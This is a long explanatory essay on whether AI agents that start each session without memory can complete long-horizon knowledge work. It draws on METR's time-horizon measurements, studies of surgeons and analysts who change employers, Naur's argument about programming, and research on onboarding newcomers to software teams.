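# Whether AI agents without persistent memory can do long-horizon knowledge work

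## What it means for an agent to work without memory

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps. It sends text to a language model, carries out the actions the model proposes, and returns the results to the model until the work is complete. Most agents work in separate sessions, each starting with only its instructions and any files or notes left by earlier sessions. Developers now want to use such agents for projects that would take a person weeks or months. People working on projects that long remember what they tried, whom they asked and why they changed their minds. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani quotes Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, comparing the agent's situation to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

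### How a language-model agent works

A language model computes a continuation of the text it receives. The continuation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and then normally leaves unchanged. Using the model does not change them. Batitskaia (2026) points out in *A model remembers nothing* that the model is therefore exactly the same after a conversation as it was before.

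A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software around the model resends the whole conversation with every new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default. A programmer can even include invented earlier replies in the request, and the model will continue as though it had written them, since it has no record to compare them with. A newer option, still in beta in December 2026, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for only five minutes after the last request, and the model still reads the full text each time.

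A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the answer it is producing. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Recent Claude models have windows of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages. An agent can still fill the window, because every file it opens and every web page it fetches goes into it.

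Performance also tends to fall before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this as "context rot," in which the model recalls information from the window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. This happens partly because the model relates tokens to one another in pairs. A text of n tokens has on the order of n² pairs, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

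The same guide defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. It sends the model the task, a list of available tools and any starting files. The model responds with a request, for example to open a spreadsheet or search the web. The harness executes the request, adds the result to the transcript and sends the longer transcript back. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer, the budget runs out or the context window fills up.

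A session is one continuous run of this kind, starting with an empty context window. Some documents, including Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, instead use "session" to mean the stored log of events. When a session ends, the context window empties and the model's weights are unchanged. The session's only lasting effects are those of its tool calls, such as saved files, sent emails and altered database entries. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

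Products that seem to run continuously work the same way. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that an "always-on" agent is inactive most of the time. An event such as an incoming message starts the agent, which works briefly, saves information about what happened, and stops, with only the saved information carrying over to the next run.

### Four grades of persistence

How much a new session knows about earlier work depends on what the harness keeps, which can be divided into four grades. In an invented case that illustrates all four, a heat pump manufacturer wants to know whether to start selling in Poland and asks an analyst for a market study. The analyst needs three months to interview installers and distributors, estimate sales by region in a spreadsheet, and write a report for the board. In the third week she stops using the trade association's sales figures because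 she finds that they count units shipped to warehouses, many of which are still unsold. Now suppose an agent does the same study in about sixty daily sessions.

In the lowest grade, the agent keeps nothing from earlier sessions. The harness deletes the files each evening, and the session on day 40 receives the same request as the session on day 1. The agent may be quite good at market studies, since the weights encode a lot of general knowledge about heating, pricing and report writing, but it can deliver only what fits into one day. The effects of earlier sessions on the outside world remain, but the agent has no record of them, so a distributor may have received the same introductory email 40 times by day 40.

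If the work product survives, day 40 begins with the draft report and the spreadsheet. The session can work out from them which regions have estimates and which chapters are empty. It has much less chance of working out what earlier sessions rejected. The association's figures are absent from the spreadsheet, nothing in the file gives a reason, and a diligent newcomer who finds them on the web may well put them in. (Comments in a spreadsheet, or the change history of a software project, blur the line somewhat, because they are notes that happen to live inside the product.)

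In the next grade, the agent also keeps notes for later sessions, such as a plan, a list of finished steps, and a log of decisions with the reasons for them. On day 40, it reads in its notes that the association's figures count warehouse stock, so it leaves those figures out. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes one way to arrange this, a directory of files that Claude can create, read, update and delete across sessions. Anthropic's guide to context engineering gives the example of an agent playing the video game Pokémon. The agent kept tallies over thousands of game steps and maps of the regions it had explored. After its context window was emptied, it read its notes and continued training sequences that lasted hours. But notes help only if an earlier session recorded the relevant information and a later one reads it, and on day 15 it may not be obvious what the agent will need on day 40.

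In the highest grade, experience changes either what the harness retrieves for later sessions or the model's weights. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced an example of changed retrieval called "dreaming". A scheduled process goes through past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the memory before the next session begins. In the heat pump study, such a process might find that three sessions had lost time on shipment figures and add a warning to every later session that opens trade association data, including sessions on a different study for a different country. A weight update would go further, because developers would train the model on the record of the sixty sessions and it would then read sales data with the same caution without retrieving a note. Dreaming is not sharply distinct from ordinary note-taking,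 since both change what a later session reads.

In the strict sense, an agent is "without persistent memory" only if nothing survives from one session to the next, since even a spreadsheet on a disk carries information forward. A looser sense also includes agents that inherit the work product or notes, because the model itself still retains nothing and has to rebuild its understanding each session by reading. This looser sense excludes only agents whose retrieval or weights change with experience.

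Published definitions differ on what counts as memory. AAIF's *Agent memory* applies the term to any information or execution state that persists beyond a single model call and remains available to the agent, which includes the history of an ongoing chat. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) is narrower. According to a summary in the Chinese press report *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (机器之心, 2026), it limits memory to knowledge that an agent gains from experience and keeps across sessions. It excludes changes to the weights, whatever a model picks up within one conversation, and compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a running session with a summary. A folder of notes is memory under both definitions, but many people would say that an agent with such a folder starts each day without memory. Any claim about what agents can do "without memory" therefore needs to specify what information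 they inherit.

Most deployed agents appear to inherit the work product or notes. AAIF lists Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and OpenClaw among the systems that keep durable context in files, and programming agents normally have access to the existing code. Dreaming, by contrast, was only a research preview when Anthropic announced it in May 2026.

### Why developers restart agents anyway

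Some developers prefer to restart agents often, even when they could keep a session running or give the agent a fuller memory, partly because restarting reduces cost. The model rereads the transcript at every turn, so a short question late in a long session costs more than the same question at the start, as Batitskaia noticed when using Claude Code. If each turn adds k tokens, a session of N turns reads roughly kN²/2 tokens in total. At 1,000 tokens per turn, 200 turns use about 20 million tokens in one session but about 5 million in four sessions of fifty turns, plus the tokens needed to bring each later session up to date. Providers can make rereading cheaper by storing the processed form of unchanged text, but a long session still involves more rereading.

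Restarts also make runs easier to reproduce, because each new session begins from instructions and files that someone can specify exactly. This helps with testing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a procedure with six independent runs of every task on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The runs would not be independent if later ones drew on earlier ones. Notes are also easier to inspect and correct than weights, because a person can open a file, find the mistaken sentence and delete it, which nobody can do with a lesson spread over billions of weights.

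Poorly kept memory can be worse than none. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment on agents facing facts that had changed, in which an agent that only added entries to its memory scored 0.21 and an agent with no memory scored 0.31. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026) reports that letting agents search transcripts of their past sessions had no benefit on software tasks, provided they had other sources of context. The author had expected the opposite and built a product on that basis. By contrast, Anthropic's announcement of dreaming includes a report from Harvey, whose agents do legal work, that completion rates in its tests rose about sixfold. That figure comes from a customer in a product announcement that doesn't describe the tasks, so it is hard to compare with the other two results.

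### What makes work long

Long-horizon work, in the sense used here, is work whose later steps depend on what happened in earlier ones, so hours are a poor measure of whether work needs memory. METR counts something as a task only if it is a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. By this criterion, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. METR's typical example of a task that really takes many hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows which repairs came before.

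Anthropic's guide to context engineering instead defines a task as long-horizon if it involves more tokens than the context window can hold. By this test, a search for a few facts in ten million words is long-horizon, because the text exceeds even a million-token window. By METR's test it is not, because the text could be divided among many sessions, none of which would need information from the others. METR's criterion is more useful for a question about memory because it does not change whenever a developer enlarges the window.

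The heat pump study contains both kinds of work. Collecting list prices from forty installers splits easily into forty separate tasks, and an agent without memory has no special difficulty with them. But choosing whom to interview in week six depends on the findings from the first five weeks.

### Onboarding and handover

Knowledge work, such as research, software development, legal drafting or market studies, mainly produces information, judgements or decisions. Some of the knowledge it requires is general, and a language model has much of that in its weights. The rest is work context, which is what a worker knows about the organisation, the project and its history that the task description does not state. METR's examples are previous conversations, familiarity with an existing code base, and tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not written down and perhaps could not. For the analyst,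 this context might include the board's aversion to franchise agreements after an expensive failure, as well as her discovery about the association's figures.

Onboarding is how a newcomer learns the standing knowledge of an organisation or project before becoming fully productive in it. This knowledge includes the product range, the board's preferences and the databases the company pays for. It changes slowly, so an organisation can write it down once and give it to every session on every project. Handover is how one worker or session passes unfinished work to the next. A handover note might record that eleven of twenty interviews are done, that chapter three is half rewritten, and that the association's figures were rejected and why. It describes the state of the work on one day and is out of date by the following evening.

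Poor onboarding and poor handovers also cause different problems. An agent with poor onboarding may produce a competent report that recommends a franchise, while one with a poor handover interviews the same distributor twice. The analyst who stays goes through onboarding once and never hands over, whereas an agent working in sixty daily sessions goes through sixty onboardings, however brief, and fifty-nine handovers.

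### Two forms of the question

One can ask whether a succession of sessions can complete long-horizon knowledge work at all, or whether it can match the cost and quality of a person who stays on the job. An agent that inherits nothing from earlier sessions cannot complete work that exceeds a single session. Whether an agent that inherits the work product or notes can complete it depends on whether the essential context can be conveyed in text.

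How an agent without memory compares with a person who stays on the project depends on how much of each session goes to catching up, how often the agent repeats or undoes earlier work, and how much the person improves by the third month. If catching up took an eighth of the effort in each of sixty sessions, the total would equal seven and a half sessions of work. That may be tolerable, since METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The harm from a mistake made on day 20 that the agent has treated as settled in forty later sessions is harder to estimate.

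## How much knowledge work depends on what the worker already knows

An agent that starts each session without memory is like a skilled newcomer. How much this limits the agent depends on how far a skilled newcomer falls behind someone who already knows the project, and few studies have compared the two on the same task. METR did so in 2025 to check its own measure of what AI agents can do.

### METR's experiment with its own code

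Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, took five recent issues (written requests for changes, such as bug reports) from a code repository that METR's staff used internally. The METR staff who maintained the repository had to resolve these issues anyway, so the researchers recorded how long that took. They also gave issues to outside contractors and ran agents built on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1).

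Maintainers then graded the solutions by hand, as they would review a colleague's pull request. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, so the researchers split it.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Contractor's time as a multiple | Agents' average scores (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1) |
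|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | – | – | – | 0, 0, 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (slight variant) | 1 | 14 | 0, 1, 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | – | – | – | 0, 0, 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 19 | 0.02, 0, 0 |

METR reports that the contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers. The clearest example of why is issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten files. The maintainers did it in less than five minutes because they knew what the files did. A contractor needed an hour and a half, and the agents failed in about thirty attempts. Issue 8 consisted of one sentence, which said that bootstrapping, a statistical procedure that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, did not reweight runs. A newcomer could not learn from that sentence where the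 resampling happens or what the weights should be.

Some of the gap came from the contractors' lack of skill. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors asked what DVC was (it tracks versions of data) and needed reminding what bootstrapping was. A contractor who used both every week would presumably have been faster without knowing anything more about METR. The agents, by contrast, knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of the repository.

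Knowledge of the repository also affected how well people could judge the work. When several maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88 to 91%, compared with 50 to 60% for contractors. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes per solution, and contractors took 8. A newcomer may therefore be slow to notice mistakes, including their own.

Only four issues have both a maintainer time and a contractor time. All four come from one repository, and none took a maintainer more than twenty minutes. The time spent on fixed steps, such as installing the software and finding the right file, is large relative to a five-minute job. The one issue that took a maintainer most of a working morning has no contractor time. The experiment is good evidence that context can matter a great deal on short tasks, but weak evidence for any particular ratio of contractor time to maintainer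 time.

### What a time horizon measures

METR ran this experiment to find out whose working hours its main measure describes. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent has an even chance of success. To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task in a collection and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, t. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each agent, the researchers fit the curve

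p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here p is the probability of success, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that took about two hours for the people METR timed. It does not measure how long the agent runs.

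The result therefore depends on who those people were. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained so that they are fair to both agents and people, and the people it times have much less context than professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs. For these reasons, it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. An eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a day of an established employee's work. Even on these self-contained tasks, Kwa and colleagues found from recordings of fifty attempts that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information.

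The pull-request results support this reading. At the time, o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes, and horizons at 80% reliability were a quarter to a sixth as long as those at 50%. If we assume a ratio of one fifth, the curve predicts that o1 would succeed on the four issues with both times about 80% of the time if the maintainers' times measure difficulty, and about a third of the time if the contractors' times do. Its actual average score, including partial credit, was 0.43, so the contractors' times predict its performance better. However, the agents and contractors did not fail in the same places. Issue 11 was tedious but manageable for a person new to the code, and close to impossible for the agents.

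Horizons have grown quickly since then. The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes. In a January 2026 note, one of the paper's main authors at METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals widened because the models were completing nearly every task in the collection. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

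METR's next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came in November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This may be partly because the models lacked context, since an evaluation's usefulness to METR depends on what METR has already tried and what it needs next. But models also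 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, where inside knowledge of an organisation should matter much less.

Two recent reanalyses bear on how literally to take the hours in METR's time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the time taken barely predicts how hard the task is for AI. One possible explanation is that the time recorded for short tasks is largely time people spend getting oriented. In the recordings that METR reviewed, people spent between 25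 and 75% of a 5-to-15-minute task reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### Surgeons and analysts who work somewhere else

The METR comparison cannot fully separate context from ability, because the contractors and maintainers are different people. Two studies of human professionals come closer, because they follow each professional in more than one organisation.

In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano studied 38,577 coronary bypass operations performed by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. Many of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital during the same period, so their results could be compared across hospitals while their training and manual skill stayed the same. Huckman and Pisano asked whether patients were less likely to die, after adjusting for how ill they were, when the surgeon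 had recently done more operations at that hospital, and whether recent operations at other hospitals also helped.

Mortality fell with a surgeon's recent practice at the same hospital, but practice at other hospitals brought no statistically significant improvement. If repetition had only kept the surgeon's technique sharp, practice elsewhere should have helped about as much. The study offers preliminary evidence that the benefit comes from familiarity with that hospital's resources, which would include its staff and equipment.

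Other explanations are possible. Doctors may refer more patients to a surgeon at the hospital where that surgeon gets good results, so good results may increase volume as well as result from it. Counting only earlier operations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't rule out some benefit from practice at other hospitals. And some of the learning may take place in the nurses and anaesthetists, as they get used to how the surgeon works. In that case an agent would face a somewhat different problem, because its colleagues would still remember how to work with it after its session ended.

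*Can They Take It With Them?* (Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda, 2008) studied about a thousand star Wall Street analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. These analysts write research on listed companies, and the study counted them as stars if fund managers named them among the best in their industry in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual survey. An analyst's skill would seem to transfer easily to a new employer, because the companies they cover and most of their clients stay the same, and they keep their knowledge of the industry.

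Even so, stars who changed banks did worse immediately, and on average the decline lasted for at least five years. It was largest for analysts who moved to a bank with weaker resources and for those who moved alone. Those who moved between comparable banks declined for about two years, while those who moved to a stronger bank or brought colleagues with them had no significant decline. Part of what looked like individual talent evidently depended on the old bank or the team. The two-year decline is the result most relevant to work context, because these analysts had similar resources at the new bank but had lost the benefit of knowing how the old one worked.

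The decline could have causes other than lost context. Banks try to hire analysts at their peak, and people at their peak tend to do less well afterwards wherever they work. Some analysts may have left because they expected their standing at the old bank to slip. Clients vote on the ranking, so it also reflects how well a bank's sales staff promote its research. These causes don't explain the finding about colleagues as easily. A star who is past their peak should decline whether or not their team moves with them, unless the stars who can bring a team are also the least likely to decline.

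Both studies suggest that general expertise and local knowledge contribute separately to performance, even among highly trained specialists doing fairly standardised work. An agent's weights supply the general expertise in every session. Neither study shows how much of the local knowledge could be written down in notes, because no one tried giving the surgeons or analysts good notes.

### Naur's argument about programs

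In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program relates to the problem it solves. He saw the code and its documents as by-products that cannot replace this understanding. His argument is a reason to expect that notes would not be enough for an agent without persistent memory.

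Naur's starting point is that real programs have to change because the activities they support change, so a view of programming has to account for modification as well as for writing the first version. To explain what a programmer needs to modify a program well, he borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea of a theory. In Ryle's sense, people have a theory of something when they can do it intelligently and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of a program can say which features of the outside world each part corresponds to and why each part is as it is, and can see how a new request resembles something the program already does.

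Naur relies most heavily on this last ability. A good modification extends the existing design, so the programmer must notice how the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur holds that rules cannot capture such similarities, just as they cannot capture how people recognise a face or a tune. Because documents consist of statements and rules, he concludes that they cannot contain a program's theory and that rebuilding it from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". Newcomers have to work alongside people who already have the theory. Once all of those people have left, Naur calls the program dead, even if it still runs, and he would generally prefer a new team to solve the problem afresh.

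As evidence, Naur describes a group of programmers who took over a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, to extend it. They had the full annotated code, written discussions of the design, and advice from the original developers. Even so, several of the extensions they proposed ignored facilities described at length in the documentation, and would have added patches to the design instead of using them. The original developers saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without that advice, the original design was still visible, but additions had made it ineffective.

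However, capable readers often rebuild this kind of understanding. Programmers take over abandoned projects whose original developers they have never met, and historians use archives to reconstruct how institutions worked. In METR's experiment, contractors new to the repository solved two of the four issues well enough for the maintainers to merge their work unchanged. Naur allows that a team might revive a dead program with considerable effort, but warns that the new theory may differ from the original and fit the code imperfectly.

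The reply also exposes a gap in the argument. Even if Naur is right that no text can state the theory, a reader might still be able to form it from a text. People learn to recognise faces by seeing them, without being given rules, and a program with its tests and change history gives a reader many examples to learn from. A reader who can also run the program, alter it and see what breaks has more evidence than the documents alone provide. Naur's premises support only the claim that having the documents differs from understanding the program, and that the reader has to work to get from one to the other. How much work it takes is an empirical question, which his compiler story can't settle because he does not compare the two groups' ability or the time they spent studying the code.

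Even the most capable reader can't recover knowledge that nothing in the text implies. For example, code may contain a strange line that one customer's old files depend on. If no comment or test mentions the customer, a brilliant reader may still conclude that the line is a mistake. Similarly, in the heat pump study, the analyst's reason for dropping the trade association's figures was simple to state, but it wasn't in her spreadsheet.

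The term "tacit knowledge" often covers both skills that people cannot fully explain and facts that they could have explained but never wrote down. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who introduced the idea, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Like Naur, he was referring to skills and recognition. An agent might regain much of that knowledge by studying the work product, because its general ability carries over to each new session. The unrecorded facts would be easy to pass on in a note, but an agent cannot recover them without one. They may well be the greater problem for an agent that inherits only the work product.

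### What happens when agents get less context

Researchers can also keep the worker the same and remove context from the task, instead of comparing experienced workers with newcomers. OpenAI did this with its GDPval test (Patwardhan et al., 2025). Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering plan. They supplied the files needed for each task, and the average task took a professional about seven hours. Other professionals compared the models' results with human ones without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, did as well as or better than the professional in just under half of the comparisons.

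The standard GDPval prompts are much more detailed than most requests at work. In a separate experiment, OpenAI cut the prompts to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, how to approach the problem and what format the result should have. OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts because it had trouble working out the missing context.

This isolates the effect of context better than any comparison between people, since the model, the files and the graders' task stayed the same. It is less direct evidence about persistent memory, because some of the missing information was still in the attached files, where a more thorough search would have found it, while the expected format was not recorded anywhere. OpenAI also did not ask professionals to work from the short prompts, and they might have guessed wrong as well. GPT-5 is more than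 a year old, so the size of its decline is weak evidence about current models. Better models should find more of what is in the files, but they still cannot look up a preference that no one has written down.

The same difficulty arises in much smaller jobs. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, asked why people still wrote their own emails when agents had horizons of about an hour. One of its researchers went through emails he had received to see what had kept an AI system from answering them. To reply about a job, the system would have to know whether he was interested and when he was free, and to follow up on a conversation, it would have to know what the two people had said. Most of these emails would take him a few minutes to answer, but an AI system would need this information however well it wrote. Some of the information is easy to provide, for example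 by giving the system access to a calendar, but recording every conversation in an office would raise serious privacy problems.

Experienced programmers made similar observations in a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

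The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 that are now obsolete, but the developers' explanations for it have dated less. One told Becker and colleagues that AI acted like a new contributor to the repository and did not choose the right place to make changes. Another described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual case of compatibility with older versions. The developers also knew what data the program would encounter, and this knowledge was "very hard to give" the model as context. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of task the developers already knew well. The tools were more useful on unfamiliar tasks, and in one case the AI found a helper function that the developer did not know existed in the project. The researchers regard these comparisons between types of task as only suggestive because the trial was too small to test them properly.

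METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

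The estimates suggest that the new recruits gained less from AI, though the intervals overlap so much that this may be chance. If familiarity with a project were the main thing limiting AI's usefulness, one might have expected them to gain more, since their projects included smaller and less mature ones. A speedup also doesn't mean that the tools had acquired the missing context, because the developers were still there to supply it. An agent working alone would lack that context.

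### Does the gap shrink on longer tasks?

Forecasters who use time horizons disagree about how to convert a newcomer's hours into an experienced employee's. A simple method is to divide by the multiple from the pull-request experiment. A task that takes a newcomer forty hours would then take someone who knew the project between two and seven, and an agent with a forty-hour horizon would be much less impressive than it sounds.

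The objection is that the multiple comes from applying months of accumulated knowledge to a job of five or twenty minutes. On a long task, the newcomer has time to learn. If an experienced employee needs a month for a project, a capable outsider might need two months, or perhaps six in a difficult field, but eighteen is hard to believe. If the experienced worker takes H hours and the newcomer first spends C hours learning, the newcomer takes 1 + C/H times as long. If C is fixed, this ratio approaches 1 as H grows.

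METR's few data points fit a fixed amount of extra time rather well. Contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than maintainers on the four issues, and these differences are far more uniform than the ratios between their times. The 93 minutes for issue 8 is probably an underestimate, because the solution scored only 0.25. The first part of issue 9 took a maintainer 235 minutes. A contractor would have needed about five and a quarter hours if the extra time were fixed at 80 minutes, but between 22 and 73 hours if contractors took 5.7 to 18.6 times as long as maintainers. METR has no contractor time for that part, which would have distinguished the two possibilities.

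A second set of figures from Kwa and colleagues points the same way. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of issues from large public software projects, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors tried six of them. Four issues estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes against an assumed 3.9. Two issues estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, about as expected. The apparent gap thus fell from a factor of about eight on the short issues to almost nothing on the longer ones. But the expected times are guesses, and any issue whose difficulty the estimators had badly underestimated would tend to end up in the shortest category, which alone would make the gap look larger there.

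However, longer tasks may also require more learning. A five-minute fix requires knowledge of one part of a project, while a three-month redesign may require most of its history and some idea of what the customers will tolerate. If C grows in proportion to H, the ratio never falls. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda's study gives some support to this, because even analysts who moved between comparable banks needed about two years to recover, and analysts are not slow learners. Most plausibly, the multiple falls well below 5 to 18 on tasks of weeks or months but stays above 1, by an amount that no one has measured.

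How much a task depends on what the worker already knows also affects how fast agents are improving by an employee's standards. If newcomers need 80 minutes to learn the context for any task, a task that takes them 160 minutes takes an experienced worker 80, and one that takes them 320 minutes takes an experienced worker 240. An agent that advanced from the first task to the second would double its time horizon on METR's scale, which uses newcomers' times, but triple it on a scale that used experienced workers' times. This applies only to tasks that require context, and METR chose most of its tasks because they do not.

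Kwa and colleagues reason that because new employees begin to be useful after about a month, an agent with a one-month horizon (167 working hours) might be able to acquire context as an employee does and then handle tasks that depend on it. But a month of self-contained work would show that an agent can persist with a difficult problem, not that it can learn how an organisation works. According to METR's January note, most projects that take people months involve collaboration, and none of the tasks in the collection at that time included back-and-forth with a person.

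The argument that the gap shrinks also depends on the newcomer remembering what they learn. A contractor who spends the first week of a three-month project learning the code can use that knowledge for the remaining eleven or twelve weeks. If an agent must spend c hours catching up before s hours of useful work in every session, the project takes 1 + c/s times as long as the useful work alone, whether it lasts a week or a year. Fast reading and good notes can reduce c.

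## How new people and new agents get up to speed

New people and new agents need much the same knowledge of a project, so research on newcomers to software teams gives some idea of how much an agent could recover by reading at the start of each session.

### What newcomers read, whom they ask and what they learn by mistake

*Moving into a New Software Project Landscape* (Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 18 people who had joined software projects at IBM, nearly all within the previous year. Most were experienced developers, so they mainly lacked knowledge of the project.

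Newcomers' first obstacle was often their tools. They waited between a week and two months for a fully working development environment, because permissions came late or the installation instructions were out of date. Once they could run and change the product, they learned fastest from small real tasks such as fixing a bug. One newcomer submitted a fix at the end of his first day. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (Ju, Sajnani and colleagues, 2021) reports that such engineering tasks make up most of onboarding.

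For *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, Begel and Simon observed eight recent graduates at Microsoft for a total of 85 hours. According to *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), an account of a talk Begel gave about this research, new developers read far more code, documentation and specifications than they wrote, and their problems came mainly from poor communication rather than a lack of technical skill.

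The IBM newcomers' early tasks usually depended on the detailed design of one component and its behaviour when running, which teams often documented least, so the newcomers had to ask colleagues, look for similar code, or try things until something worked. One was working on a bug report when a colleague told him that the reported behaviour was intentional, because the feature had to comply with a standard. A detailed history of past bugs could explain such decisions, but some entries contained little more than "Bug Fixed".

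Good explanations could also come too early. One newcomer thought someone might have explained the architecture to him very well on his first day, but the explanation meant little until he had worked with the parts. Another attended many architecture meetings early on and could replay the recordings, but by the time he knew what to ask, the people who could have answered had moved to another project.

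### How long onboarding takes

*Developer Fluency* (2010), by Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus, tracked how developers' output changed with their time on a project. The number of tasks a developer completed per month levelled off within a few months in three small and medium-sized projects, but took up to twelve months in large ones. When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for task difficulty, productivity kept rising throughout the three years they measured.

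The tasks also became steadily more central to the project, mattering more to customers and affecting more of the system. This may be partly because managers give important work to people they have come to trust. Even so, counting tasks misses much of what a developer gains after the first year.

Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, in *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, found a similar order of progress in eight Microsoft product groups. They measured how long new hires took to match the median existing employee. New hires caught up first in how often they submitted code, then in how many lines they changed, and last in how many files they changed, which requires a broader understanding of the product. Microsoft kept the times confidential, so the researchers reported them as percentages of the longest time. Across the groups, the median was 32–45% for submissions and 68–100% for files.

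New hires with at least a year of previous experience took about 20% longer than recent graduates to make their first submission, and about 22% longer to catch up in the number of files changed. Senior hires may get harder tasks, so the comparison does not show that experience is useless, but it suggests that an agent's broad knowledge of programming may save it less onboarding than one might expect. In an accompanying survey, about two thirds of recent hires said that poor documentation delayed their first submission.

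### Brooks's law and the cost of teaching

Newcomers also take up the time of the people who teach them. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, described this effect in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) with Brooks's law, that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". He called the law an outrageous oversimplification.

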